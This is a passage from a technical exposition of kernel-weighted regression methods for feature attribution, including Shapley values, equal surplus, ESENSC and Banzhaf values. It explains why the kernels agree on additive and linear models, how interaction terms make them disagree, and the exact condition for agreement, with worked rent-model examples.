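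Negative weights matter more, because they can make the objective negative and may leave it without a minimum. Faigle and Grabisch show that some negative weights are harmless. Let q be the total weight of the coalitions that contain a given feature i, and p the total weight of those that contain both i and another given feature j. They require q > p ≥ 0, but q > p is enough when efficiency is imposed. The difference q − p is the total weight of the coalitions that contain i but not j, which the scaling condition sets to 1. As long as this difference is positive, the objective curves upward in every direction that efficiency allows. All errors are zero at φ = a, so the slope is also zero there, and a is still the only minimum.

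In FESP, one of the weights *w* and 1 − *w* can be negative, but they always sum to 1, so the rule returns *a* for any fixed *w*. The formula that chooses *w* becomes 0/0 in an additive game, because the solo gains and the drops both sum to the total. The choice of *w* doesn't affect the shares, but a program has to handle the division by zero.

The argument also applies to sampled coalitions. For an additive game computed without noise, Kernel SHAP's estimate is exact once the sampled coalitions determine the shares. With 30 features and efficiency imposed, as few as 29 well-chosen coalitions can be enough.

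### Proofs without the zero-error argument

Hiraki and colleagues call the result Property A.1 and prove it from their closed form, so their version covers symmetric kernels with efficiency. The proof starts from the previous section's formula for φ_i − φ_j, which is a weighted sum of the differences v(S with i) − v(S with j). In an additive game, the other members of S contribute the same amount to both values, so every difference equals a_i − a_j. Because the weights add up to 1, φ_i − φ_j also equals a_i − a_j. So φ_j − a_j is the same for all features, and it must be zero because the φ_j and the a_j have the same sum.

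The unscaled kernel gives the wrong shares because its weights in this formula sum to 2/3, which shrinks the differences between features from 1 to 2/3.

By Property A.1, each share also equals v(N) − v(N without j). So if a model is known to be additive, n + 1 values of the game are enough to compute the shares under every kernel.

The same result follows from marginal contributions, without regression. In an additive game, feature j adds a_j to every coalition it joins, so any weighted average of its marginal contributions is a_j if the weights sum to 1. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value at any inclusion probability, leave-one-out and add-one-alone are all such averages. The feature's contribution in a single order of arrival is one too, although in most other games it depends heavily on the order.

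Not every kernel rule is such an average, though, as the balcony's inflated share under ES showed. The averaging argument therefore doesn't cover ES, which returns a_j in an additive game because there is no surplus to share.

### Agreement as an axiom

Game theorists usually require this behaviour. They call additive games inessential because a coalition earns no more than its members would separately. In Kultti and Salonen's definition, a rule has the inessential game property if it gives each player j exactly a_j in every additive game.

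Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, call the same requirement the projection axiom. They wanted to measure a player's prospects in a game, not divide a total fairly, so they dropped efficiency and kept linearity, symmetry and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that nobody gets a negative value if adding players never makes a coalition worse off. These three conditions don't fix the scale, since twice the Banzhaf value also satisfies them. The projection axiom does. In a game where player 1 adds 1 to every coalition and nobody else adds anything, it forces the weights on marginal contributions to sum to 1. Dubey and colleagues call the resulting rules semivalues, and the Shapley value is the only efficient one.

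The projection axiom follows from the more familiar dummy axiom, under which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives that amount. Every player in an additive game is of this kind. The reverse does not hold, since ES satisfies the projection axiom but violates the dummy axiom for the balcony, because the other two features interact.

According to Kultti and Salonen, Ruiz and colleagues proved that a rule comes from a non-negative symmetric kernel if and only if it satisfies the inessential game property, efficiency, linearity, symmetry and coalitional monotonicity. Coalitional monotonicity means that raising v(S) for one coalition S never lowers the shares of its members.

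The formula with the constants b_1 to b_(n−1) at the end of the previous section helps explain this theorem. The inessential game property requires the constants to average 1, and coalitional monotonicity requires them not to be negative. The solidarity value fails only the inessential game property. In the example, its constants average 5/12, so it shrinks the differences between features to 5/12 of their size and gives about 1.58, 2 and 2.42.

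Kultti and Salonen also prove, more generally, that a linear rule has the inessential game property exactly when it returns the additive game closest to the original under some measure of distance between games. Faigle and Grabisch (2019) prove a similar equivalence as their main result in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Game*. These distances are more general than kernels because they can also weight products of the errors on two different coalitions.

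Linearity makes the property useful for models that are only partly additive. Adding an additive game to any other game raises feature j's share by exactly a_j, whatever the kernel. Suppose the balcony supplement in the original rent model rises from 80 to 280 dollars. The balcony's share then rises by 100 dollars under every kernel, from 40 to 140 with Shapley weights and from 56.67 to 156.67 with ES. The 16.67-dollar difference between the two kernels comes entirely from the interaction between area and location, which the new supplement does not change.

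### The same result in statistics

Weighted regression behaves the same way outside feature attribution. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a regression coefficient well specified if it doesn't depend on how the explanatory variables are distributed. Weighting by a function of these variables changes only their distribution, so it leaves a well-specified coefficient unchanged. The slopes in ordinary least squares are well specified exactly when the average response is a linear function of the explanatory variables.

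In the regression over coalitions, the explanatory variables are the on-off indicators of the features, the response is v(S) − v(∅), and the kernel plays the part of the distribution. Let Z be a table with one row per coalition and a 1 for each feature present, W a diagonal matrix of the weights and y the list of responses. With the intercept fixed at v(∅) and no efficiency constraint, the solution is

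φ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

In an additive game, y = Za, so the product on the right becomes (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹(ZᵀWZ)a. If the inverse exists, the weights cancel and leave a.

Buja and colleagues use reweighting to test whether a linear equation is adequate. In one example, they regress the number of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts on characteristics of the tracts, with weights that favour low, middle or high values of one characteristic at a time. The coefficient for the minority share of the population is negative when the weights favour tracts with a low share and positive when they favour tracts with a high share, so a single coefficient describes the relationship badly.

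One can test a game for additivity in the same way. If two kernels that both determine the shares give different answers for the same prediction, the game is not additive. But the test can miss an interaction, because some pairs of kernels, such as the Shapley and uniform kernels, also agree on the original rent model.

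## What does every kernel return for a linear regression?

A linear regression predicts with a constant plus a weighted sum of the features:

f(x) = β0 + β1x1 + ... + βnxn

Each term uses only one feature, so the model is additive and every kernel gives the same shares. Hiraki and colleagues state these shares as Property A.2 in the appendix to their 2024 paper:

φ_j = β_j(x_j − E[X_j])

Feature j gets its coefficient times the difference between its value in this case and its mean. As in the previous section, this requires that the kernel determine the shares uniquely and that the averages be interventional if features are correlated.

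### Why the intercept drops out

In any additive model, feature j's share is f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]. In a linear regression, f_j(x_j) = β_jx_j, so the share is β_j(x_j − E[X_j]). The definition of an additive model has no separate constant, but we can add the intercept β0 to any of the functions, for example f1(x1) = β0 + β1x1. This doesn't change feature 1's share, because β0 is in both f1(x1) and E[f1(X1)] and cancels when we subtract.

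In terms of the game, β0 is part of every v(S), including the baseline, so it cancels from every marginal contribution.

The intercept does affect the baseline, which is β0 plus the sum of β_jE[X_j]. Corollary 1 (Linear SHAP) in Lundberg and Lee (2017) gives the correct shares but mistakenly sets the constant φ_0 equal to the intercept, although elsewhere in the paper φ_0 is the value of the empty coalition. The two are equal only if the terms β_jE[X_j] sum to zero, for example when every feature has been centered to have mean zero.

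### A worked example

Suppose a linear regression has an intercept of 10 and coefficients of 2, −1 and 0.5. The features' means are 3, 1 and 6, and their values in the case being explained are 5, 4 and 10. The baseline is 10 + 6 − 1 + 3 = 18 and the prediction is 10 + 10 − 4 + 5 = 21, so the features' shares have to sum to the difference, 3.

| Feature | β_j(x_j − E[X_j]) | Add-one-alone | Leave-one-out |
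|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 · (5 − 3) = 4 | 22 − 18 = 4 | 21 − 17 = 4 |
| 2 | −1 · (4 − 1) = −3 | 15 − 18 = −3 | 21 − 24 = −3 |
| 3 | 0.5 · (10 − 6) = 2 | 20 − 18 = 2 | 21 − 19 = 2 |

Add-one-alone uses the baseline and the three single-feature coalitions, while leave-one-out uses the full coalition and the three pairs. Together they use all eight entries of the game without overlap, yet they give the same shares.

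If φ_0 were 10, as in Corollary 1, the explanation would add up to 13 instead of 21. The missing 8 is the sum of the terms β_jE[X_j].

### A contribution to one prediction

The formula is older than SHAP. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, call it the "situational importance" of a feature's value and credit it to a 1982 book on regression by C. H. Achen. They started from it to build a general method and arrived at the Shapley value, so they already knew that situational importance and the Shapley value agree on additive models. Lundberg and Lee cite them for the linear case. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that the result was known for SHAP, and their Property A.2 extends it to every symmetric kernel with efficiency.

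Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the difference between a coefficient and a contribution with the model 2x1 − 3x2 + 4, where both features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For the case (1/2, 1/3), the contributions are 1 and −1. They are equal in size although the coefficients are not, and they cancel, so the prediction equals the average prediction of 4.

A coefficient measures how much the prediction changes when a feature rises by one unit, and it is the same for every case. A feature's share also depends on how far its value is from the mean, and in which direction. If feature 1 in the worked example had the value 2 instead of 5, its share would be −2 despite its positive coefficient. At a value of 3 its share would be zero, although raising the feature by one unit would still raise the prediction by 2.

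The share also depends on the data used to compute the mean. If feature 1 averaged 5 in those data, its share for the same case and model would be zero.

The share doesn't depend on the units of measurement. If feature 3 is a length in metres, converting it to centimetres divides its coefficient by 100 and multiplies its distance from the mean by 100, so its share is still 2. Because coefficients change with the units, they are comparable as measures of importance only after standardising the features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out, whereas the shares are all in the units of the prediction.

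### Squares, splines and products

Statisticians call a regression linear if it is linear in its coefficients, so it can include squares and products of features. The kernels agree only if no term combines different features.

A squared term passes this test. Suppose the worked example has an extra term 0.5·x1², and feature 1 has a variance of 4. The average of X1² is 3² + 4 = 13, so the new term adds 0.5 · (25 − 13) = 6 to feature 1's share. The share rises from 4 to 10 under every kernel. Counting x1 and x1² as two separate features would give them 4 and 6.

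A curved term requires more care with the averages. In a purely linear model, replacing the unknown features with their means gives v(S) in a single run. Lundberg and Lee list this shortcut as an optional simplification. With the squared term, the shortcut would use 3² = 9 instead of 13 and give feature 1 a share of 12. The kernels would still agree with each other, but the shares would explain the distance from the prediction for an average case (22.5) instead of the distance from the average prediction (24.5).

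Splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, work the same way. A spline of one feature usually enters a regression as several columns, but together they form a single function of that feature. The feature's share is the height of the fitted curve at the feature's value minus the curve's average height. Štrumbelj and Kononenko recommend plotting these heights, because in an additive model one curve per feature shows every contribution to every prediction.

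A product of two features, such as the central premium in the original rent model, fails the test.

One can restore additivity by entering the product as its own column and treating that column as a separate feature. For the rent model, the new column is the "central floor area", which equals the floor area for central flats and 0 for all others. The model then has three features:

rent = 210 + 10 · area + 5 · central area + 80 · balcony

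Central area averages 30 square metres, because half the flats are central and the average flat has 60. For the flat of 80 square metres, every kernel gives 200 dollars to area, 250 to central area and 40 to the balcony, which still sum to 490 dollars. This includes equal surplus (ES), which gave the balcony 56.67 dollars with area and location as the features.

The predictions are the same in both versions, so whether a game is additive depends on the list of features as well as on the model. However, the new list no longer gives a share for location, which is probably what a tenant would want to know. The coalition that contains area but not central area also combines this flat's 80 square metres with the central area of other flats, such as 60 square metres, and no flat can have both.

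*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses this problem for a model with features X1, X2 and X3 = X1X2. Interventional averages require the model's output for inputs where X3 does not equal X1X2. A flexible model was not trained on such inputs, so its output for them may have little to do with what it learned. For a linear regression, the problem affects only how the shares are interpreted, because the shares themselves depend only on the coefficients and the column means.

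### Does this justify using the kernels on other models?

Hiraki and colleagues describe Property A.2 as "one of the justifications" for applying their rules to any prediction model. Linear models are a reasonable starting point because there is little dispute about how to attribute their predictions. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, call a feature's coefficient times its distance from a baseline value the "canonical definition" for linear models, and say that nonlinear models need a new one. The new definition would be hard to defend if it contradicted the old one on linear models.

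Some rules fail this check. Kumar and colleagues consider one that gives nothing to null features, those that contribute nothing, and divides the total equally among the rest. It satisfies efficiency and gives equal shares to features with equal contributions. (Their printed formula divides by the number of null features, but it should divide by the number of non-null features.) In the worked example, this rule gives each feature 1, although the second feature lowers the prediction by 3. The solidarity value from the previous section also fails.

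The check is worth making, but it can't be used to choose between kernels because they all pass. ES and the Shapley value both pass, although they give the balcony different attributions in the original rent model. Methods outside the family pass too. Integrated Gradients, which Butler and colleagues build on, moves in a straight line from a baseline case to the case being explained and adds up the model's response to each feature along the way. If the baseline has the mean value of every feature, the attributions in the worked example are again 4, −3 and 2.

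Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already rejected leave-one-out, which earlier general methods used, although they note that it reproduces the linear formula. They tried it on a model that predicts 1 if at least one of two on-off features is on, and 0 otherwise, where each feature is on half the time. When both are on, the prediction is 1, and making either feature unknown doesn't change it. Leave-one-out therefore gives both features a share of zero, even though the prediction is above the average of 3/4. They concluded that a method has to vary all subsets of features, which led them to the Shapley value.

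The Shapley value gives each of the two features 1/8, as does every symmetric kernel with efficiency, because the features are interchangeable and have to share the difference of 1/4 equally. The example is a good argument against leave-one-out, but it gives no reason to prefer the Shapley kernel to the other kernels of this kind.

The justification is weakest where it moves from linear models to all models. Property A.2 concerns only the additive part of a game, on which the kernels cannot differ, so it doesn't test how a kernel divides the interactions.

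If a model is nearly additive, all kernels give shares close to the additive ones. In the original rent model, the balcony's shares under ES and ENSC, its leave-one-out counterpart, differ by 33.33 dollars. If the central premium were 50 cents per square metre instead of 5 dollars, they would differ by 3.33 dollars. Agreement with linear regression counts in favour of the whole family of kernels for nearly additive models, but the choice of kernel matters least for these models.

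Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. An axiom that both methods satisfy can't settle that question.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the Shapley value owes much of its appeal to additive models. With independent features, they derive the same attribution, β_j(x_j − E[X_j]), and observe that it fits the common intuition that a large coefficient in a linear model means an important feature, if the features are suitably scaled. They make a similar point about one of the Shapley value's axioms, which requires the shares for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the shares for each. This seems natural if the model itself is a sum, but they see less reason for it otherwise.

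Kumar and colleagues contrast the linear model with one that multiplies all its features, which are independent and have a mean of zero. If any feature is unknown, the average prediction is zero, so every coalition except the full one has a value of zero. With three features whose values are 10, 3 and 1, the prediction is 30 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 10, as it would for any other values with a product of 30. They consider this as uninformative as an equal split would be for a linear model, at least for someone who wants to know which change to the input would alter the prediction most. With these coalition values, the closed form for symmetric kernels also gives each feature 10. All the kernels therefore agree on this model too, and the objection applies to the whole family.

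## How do interactions make the kernels disagree, and when do they not?

In the original rent model, the interaction between area and location is the only reason the balcony gets 23.33 dollars under ENSC but 56.67 under equal surplus (ES). With a general formula for how a kernel divides an interaction of any size, we can explain these two numbers and identify the non-additive games on which the kernels still agree.

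### Splitting a game into interaction terms

The interaction term d_T is the part of the game that appears only when all the features in T are present. For a single feature, it is the solo gain v(j) − v(∅). For two features, it is whatever remains of their joint value after subtracting the baseline and both solo gains:

d_ij = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

Larger terms follow the same pattern. One takes v(T) and subtracts the baseline and the terms of all smaller subsets of T. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, describe the result as the incremental worth of a coalition. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, and it is also known as the Möbius transform of the game. Adding the terms back together restores the game:

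v(S) = v(∅) + (sum of d_T over all non-empty T contained in S)

The flat has four non-zero terms: 250 dollars for area, 150 for location, 40 for the balcony, and 50 for area and location together. The last term equals 5 · (80 − 60) · (1 − 0.5), the premium per square metre times each feature's difference from its mean. For a central flat of 40 square metres, this term would be −50 dollars, because the premium for a central location is smaller than usual in a small flat.

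The regression is linear in the game, so a feature's share in a sum of games is the sum of its shares in the individual games. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses the fact that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. The unanimity game for a set of features T is worth 1 if all the features in T are present and 0 otherwise, and its weight is the term d_T. We therefore only need to know how a kernel divides one unanimity game of each size.

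### How a kernel divides one term

Suppose the features in T, of which there are t, produce an interaction term of 1, and the game contains nothing else. Under a symmetric kernel with efficiency, each member of T gets the same share m and each of the other n − t features gets the same share q. Efficiency gives the first equation:

t · m + (n − t) · q = 1

The second comes from the formula behind the closed form, which expresses φ_i − φ_j as a weighted sum of the differences v(S with i) − v(S with j). Let i be a member and j a non-member. Then v(S with j) is always 0, because i is missing. The other value, v(S with i), is 1 if S contains all the remaining members and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two shares is therefore the total weight of the coalitions that contain T but not j. There are C(n−t−1, s−t) such coalitions of size s, so members exceed non-members by

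β_t = Σ π(s) · C(n−t−1, s−t), summed over s from t to n − 1

where π(s) is the scaled weight. Solving the two equations gives

m = [1 + (n − t) · β_t] / n  and  q = [1 − t · β_t] / n

When t = 1, the scaling condition sets the sum for β_1 to 1. Then m = 1 and q = 0, so each feature receives all of its own solo gain, which is the same result as for additive games.

For the Shapley kernel, each summand in β_t is C(s−1, t−1) / [t · C(n−1, t)]. The numerators add up to C(n−1, t), so β_t = 1/t. Each member therefore gets 1/t of the term, and non-members get nothing. Il Idrissi and colleagues use this equal split among the members as an alternative definition of the Shapley value.

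Under other kernels, a positive term raises the non-members' attributions if β_t is less than 1/t and lowers them if it is greater. The next table gives β_t for sizes from 2 to n − 1. The last three columns show the percentage of a term that goes to the non-members combined when there are ten features.

| Kernel | β_t | Two-way term | Three-way term | Five-way term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
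| Single features (ES) | 0 | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| One feature missing (ENSC) | 1 | −80% | −140% | −200% |
| Both ends, half each | 1/2 | 0 | −35% | −75% |
| Uniform | 1/2^(t−1) | 0 | 17.5% | 34.4% |
| Linear | (n + t − 1) / (n · 2^(t−1)) | −8% | 7% | 28.1% |
| Exponential | (2/3)^(t−1) | −26.7% | −23.3% | 0.6% |

ES divides every interaction equally among all ten features. ENSC instead gives features outside the interaction a share of the opposite sign, so the five members of a five-way interaction together receive three times its value. The concave kernel gives −5.5%, 10.7% and 30.7%, similar to the linear kernel.

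For some kernels, the direction depends on the size of the interaction. With each additional member, β_t halves under the uniform kernel and falls by a third under the exponential kernel. For large interactions, 1/t falls more slowly than either, so the non-members eventually gain under both kernels.

Only the Shapley kernel has zeros in every column. The values of β_t determine the weights, starting with π(n−1) = β_(n−1) and working down one size at a time, so a kernel with β_t = 1/t at every size must be the Shapley kernel. Il Idrissi and colleagues discuss the Harsanyi set, a broad class of rules that divide each term only among that term's members, though not necessarily equally. The Shapley value is the only rule in that set that comes from an efficient symmetric kernel.

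### Why a feature outside the interaction gains or loses

If the additive example with contributions (1, 2, 3) gains an interaction of 6 between features 1 and 2, the total to divide rises from 6 to 12. Feature 3 is not part of the interaction, so it still adds exactly 3 to every coalition.

| Kernel | β_2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, uniform | 1/2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
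| Single features (ES) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| One feature missing (ENSC) | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Linear, exponential | 2/3 | 4.33 | 5.33 | 2.33 |
| Concave | 8/13 | 4.23 | 5.23 | 2.54 |

The interaction is worth 0 when only one of its two features is present and 6 when both are, so no additive division can match it exactly. The regression must leave some errors, and the kernel determines where they add least to the weighted loss.

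The Shapley value divides the interaction as (3, 3, 0). These shares fit the coalitions {1, 2} and {3}. On the other four, {1}, {2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the sum of the shares is 3 too high. Moving a small amount from features 1 and 2, half from each, to feature 3 improves the fit on {1} and {2}, because their sums fall. The fit gets worse on {1, 3} and {2, 3}, because feature 3 gains twice as much as the other feature loses.

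If single features and pairs have the same weight, these two effects cancel and feature 3's attribution stays at 3. If single features have more weight, shifting some of the interaction to feature 3 reduces the total error, and ES is the extreme case. If pairs have more weight, as under ENSC and all the kernels based on LIME's idea of locality, the regression lowers feature 3's attribution below 3.

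The size of this adjustment depends on the interaction, not on feature 3. If the interaction were 12 instead of 6, ENSC would give feature 3 a share of −1, even though feature 3 raises the prediction by 3 in every coalition.

The regression has this difficulty because it has no column for the interaction. Tsai and colleagues add columns for interactions up to a chosen maximum size, and fit shares for groups of features as well as for single features. With a column for each pair, the regression fits the example exactly, giving contributions of 1, 2 and 3 and an interaction of 6. The zero-error argument then applies to this larger regression, so all weights that determine every column's coefficient give the same result. The explanation is longer, however, with up to 45 pairs for ten features.

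### Rules without efficiency

If the regression doesn't impose efficiency, non-members can get zero attribution from the term. Under a weighted Banzhaf value, each other feature is independently present with probability p. A member contributes the whole term if the other t − 1 members are present, and nothing otherwise. Each member therefore gets p^(t−1) of the term, and each non-member gets zero.

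The shares then generally don't add up to the term. In the example with the interaction of 6, the ordinary Banzhaf value (p = 1/2) gives (4, 5, 3), which happens to be efficient because each of the two interacting features gets half of the interaction. LIME's kernel with p = 2/3 gives (5, 6, 3), which adds up to 14 instead of 12. Leave-one-out (p = 1) gives the full interaction to both features, so the shares are (7, 8, 3). Add-one-alone (p = 0) ignores the interaction and gives (1, 2, 3).

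Imposing efficiency on the exponential kernel only shifts all these shares by the same amount, so the gap between members and non-members stays at p^(t−1), the value of β_t in the table above. With p = 2/3, the shares are 2 too high in total, so each feature loses 0.67 and feature 3 ends up with 2.33. Feature 3's share falls because the excess created by features 1 and 2 is subtracted equally from all three features.

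The Shapley value gives each member of a t-feature interaction a share of 1/t, which is the average of the weighted Banzhaf share, p^(t−1), over all p between 0 and 1. Averaging weighted Banzhaf values over p therefore gives Shapley values. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) turn this into a fast algorithm for decision trees, which they have added to the XGBoost library. A feature's weighted Banzhaf value is a polynomial in p whose degree is one less than the size of the largest interaction. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard integration method, can integrate such a polynomial exactly using only a few values of p. Eight values are enough for interactions of up to 16 features, and in their experiments eight also reached machine precision for deeper trees.

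### Non-additive models on which all the kernels agree

Hiraki and colleagues (2024) state in Property A.1 that the kernels agree on additive models. They then restate this as meaning that different rules give different results when the model is not additive. That is the converse of the property, and it is false. In the introduction to the same appendix, they correctly state that the rules can differ only if the model is non-additive.

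The kernels can agree on an input even when the model has an interaction. In the rent model, a central flat of 60 square metres has the average floor area, so its interaction term is 5 · (60 − 60) · (1 − 0.5) = 0. The game for this flat is therefore additive although the model is not, and every kernel gives 0 dollars to area, 150 to location and 40 to the balcony.

Kernels can also agree when interactions are present. Hiraki and colleagues' own Property A.4, which they state without proof, says that with one or two features all their rules give the same attributions for any model. With two features, 1 is the only coalition size between 0 and n, and the scaling condition sets its weight to 1. This leaves just one efficient symmetric kernel. The first feature gets

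φ_1 = [v(1) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(2)] / 2

and the second gets the rest. If the rent model had no balcony term, for example, area would get 275 dollars and location 175, each receiving half of the interaction. Efficiency is essential here. Leave-one-out would give 300 and 200 dollars, which add up to 500 instead of 450.

More generally, every efficient symmetric kernel divides an interaction of all n features equally, because no feature is outside the interaction. Kumar and colleagues based an objection to the Shapley value on such an interaction, a product of mean-zero features, so all the kernels gave the same attributions there.

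### Pairwise interactions and complement-symmetric kernels

The Shapley and uniform kernels agree on the example with the interaction of 6, and would agree with any number of features. Both are complement-symmetric, meaning that a coalition of size s has the same weight as one of size n − s. Every such kernel has β_2 = 1/2 when there are at least three features.

To see this, write out the sum for β_2 and then write it again with π(n−s) in place of π(s), which changes nothing. In the first version the weight π(s) has the factor C(n−3, s−2), and in the second it has the factor C(n−3, s−1). Together these make C(n−2, s−1), so adding the two versions gives

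2 · β_2 = Σ π(s) · C(n−2, s−1) = 1

because the last sum is the scaling condition. Each pairwise term therefore goes in equal halves to its two members.

A special case is Property A.3, which Hiraki and colleagues also leave unproved. Under this property, the Shapley value and the least-squares prenucleolus, the rule that the uniform kernel produces, are the same for up to three features. The only possible interactions among three features are the pairwise ones and the full three-way one, and the two kernels agree on both.

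A second explanation for why pairwise terms cause no disagreement also covers kernels that are not symmetric. Efficiency requires the shares of a coalition S and those of its complement, the features it leaves out, to add up to the total, so one sum determines the other. If both coalitions have the same weight, fitting them separately gives the same shares as fitting the average of what S adds to the baseline and what the prediction loses when S becomes unknown. For the interaction of 6 between features 1 and 2, this average is 6 if S contains both, 3 if it contains one and 0 if it contains neither. This is an additive game with 3 for each member, so the regression can fit it exactly and the weights don't affect the shares, just as for an additive model.

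Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, use this identity to show that Kernel SHAP can be exact with a small sample. Covert and Lee had proposed drawing each coalition together with its complement to reduce random variation. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if the game has no interactions beyond pairs, Kernel SHAP gives the exact Shapley values from any n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. They also prove that, for such games, averaging over one order of arrival and its reverse gives the exact values. The SHAP documentation already contained this second claim, but they could not find a proof. For 30 features, either method needs 60 values of the game instead of more than a billion.

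Many models have only pairwise interactions. Examples include regressions with products of two features and sums of decision trees with at most two splits on any path from root to leaf. Each leaf in such a tree depends on at most two features, even if the whole tree uses three.

### ESENSC and the Shapley value

The half-and-half mixture of ES and ENSC comes from another complement-symmetric kernel, the both-ends kernel with w = 1/2. Hiraki and colleagues (2026) modify this mixture slightly to obtain ESENSC. They give each feature the average of its solo gain and its drop from the full coalition, then divide the rest of the total equally among only those features whose gain or drop is not zero. ESENSC needs at most 2n + 2 values of the game.

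By their Corollary 3, ESENSC equals the Shapley value in every game without interactions beyond pairs. A feature's solo gain contains none of its pairwise terms and its drop contains all of them, so the average of the two contains half of each term, as the Shapley value does. These averages already add up to the total, so there is no remainder to spread, and the restriction on which features receive a remainder makes no difference.

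For larger interactions, the division formula with β_t = 1/2 gives the difference from the Shapley value. If no feature is excluded from the spreading step, each member of a positive term gets more than under the Shapley value, by (t − 2)(n − t)/(2tn) of the term, and each non-member gets less, by (t − 2)/(2n) of the term. Appendix B of the ESENSC paper derives the same two fractions directly from the rule and shows that a feature's two shares differ by at most half the combined absolute size of all terms with 3 to n − 1 members.

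The appendix includes a game with four features in which ESENSC gives feature 1 a share of −0.05, even though it never lowers the value of any coalition. Feature 1 has a solo gain of 0.1, the other three features have a three-way interaction of 1, and all four have an interaction of −0.1. Under ESENSC, feature 1 gets 0.1 for its solo gain, loses 0.125 from the three-way interaction, although it isn't part of it, and loses 0.025 as its quarter of the four-way interaction. The Shapley value gives feature 1 a share of 0.075 because it doesn't subtract anything for the three-way interaction.

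The full interaction of all n features normally makes no difference, because both rules divide it equally. It can make a difference if ESENSC excludes a feature that does have an effect. Suppose three features have solo gains of 1, 2 and 0, with an interaction of 6 between features 1 and 3 and an interaction of −6 among all three. Feature 3 adds nothing by itself and nothing when it joins last, because its two interactions then cancel. ESENSC therefore excludes it and gives (2.5, 0.5, 0). The Shapley value and the unmodified half-and-half mixture are both (2, 0, 1).

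### Three-way interactions separate Shapley from uniform

The Shapley and uniform kernels can disagree only when there are at least four features. Suppose a game with four features consists of a single interaction of 12 among features 1, 2 and 3. The Shapley kernel has β_3 = 1/3 and gives (4, 4, 4, 0). The uniform kernel has β_3 = 1/4 and gives (3.75, 3.75, 3.75, 0.75), so it attributes a sixteenth of the interaction to feature 4, which is not involved in it.

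The half-and-half kernel gives (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, −1.5), an error in the other direction. ESENSC excludes feature 4, whose gain and drop are both zero, and divides the 12 equally among the other three, as the Shapley value does.

Sampling can produce a similar effect even with the Shapley kernel. Mayer and Wüthrich construct a game with five features in which the first two interact only with each other and the last three only among themselves, including a three-way term. The exact Shapley value of the first feature is −0.8153. A single order of arrival and its reverse reproduce this value, but a regression on 100 randomly drawn coalitions and their complements gives −0.8593. Random draws don't give coalitions of the same size exactly the same weight, so part of the three-way term is credited to features outside it. The pairwise terms don't contribute to the error because the paired regression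 handles them exactly. A larger sample reduces this error, but the 0.75 under the uniform kernel remains however many coalitions one evaluates.

### The exact condition for agreement

Collecting the terms by size gives a formula for a feature's share in any game. Let D_t be the sum of all terms of size t, and let M_(i,t) be the sum of those that contain feature i. The division formula then becomes

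φ_i = d_i + Σ [D_t / n + β_t · (M_(i,t) − t · D_t / n)], summed over t from 2 to n

Each term of size t contains t features, so t · D_t / n is the average of M_(i,t) over all features. Every feature gets an equal share of each D_t, plus an adjustment based on how far its M_(i,t) is above or below that average. The kernel affects only the adjustment, through β_t. For t = n the adjustment is zero, because every feature belongs to the full term.

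All efficient symmetric kernels therefore agree if and only if, for each size t from 2 to n − 1, every feature has the same total of interaction terms of that size. The condition is necessary because the weights and the values β_2 to β_(n−1) determine each other. Small changes to a kernel with positive weights at every size can therefore change each β_t separately, and if the features' totals differed at some size t, changing β_t alone would change the shares. It is enough to compare the n − 1 kernels that put all their weight on a single coalition size, since every other kernel's shares are a weighted average of theirs.

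Appendix B of the ESENSC paper contains a version of this condition for the comparison with the Shapley value. For each size, it compares the average term that includes a feature with the average term that doesn't. If the two averages are equal, M_(i,t) equals t · D_t / n. The appendix requires this only for sizes 3 and up, because ESENSC and the Shapley value treat pairs the same way.

Interactions can satisfy the condition without involving all the features at once. Suppose four features have solo gains of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with an interaction of 6 between features 1 and 2 and another of 6 between features 3 and 4. Each feature's pairwise interactions total 6, so every kernel gives (4, 5, 6, 7). If the second interaction were 10 instead, features 3 and 4 would have above-average totals, and the kernels would disagree.

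Such a balance may hold for one prediction but is hard to maintain for all of them. If the features are independent, an interaction term averages to zero over the data values of any feature in it. If the condition holds in every possible case, then for any two features i and j and each size below n, the terms of that size with i but not j must have the same sum as those with j but not i. Averaging over the values of feature i makes the first sum zero and leaves the second unchanged, so the second sum is zero in every case. For any set T in that second sum, averaging over all features outside T leaves only d_T, which must therefore be zero.

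With independent features, the kernels agree on every prediction only if the model is a sum of single-feature functions plus, at most, one interaction that involves all n features and contains no smaller ones. Any model with two features satisfies this. With three or more features, even one pairwise interaction makes the kernels disagree on some predictions. In the rent model, they disagree for every flat whose area is not 60 square metres.

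## When can kernels disagree even though the model is additive?

The proof that kernels agree has two steps. An additive model produces an additive game, and the regression then fits that game without error. The first step can fail if the value function is conditional and the features are correlated, or if the model's output changes scale, for example from log-odds to probabilities. The second step fails if the regression includes a penalty. Sampling doesn't cause disagreement if the whole game is additive, but it can if only some of the features are additive.

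### Correlated features create interaction terms

Unlike the interventional value function, the conditional one uses only cases that match the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

If two features are correlated, knowing one changes the average of the other.

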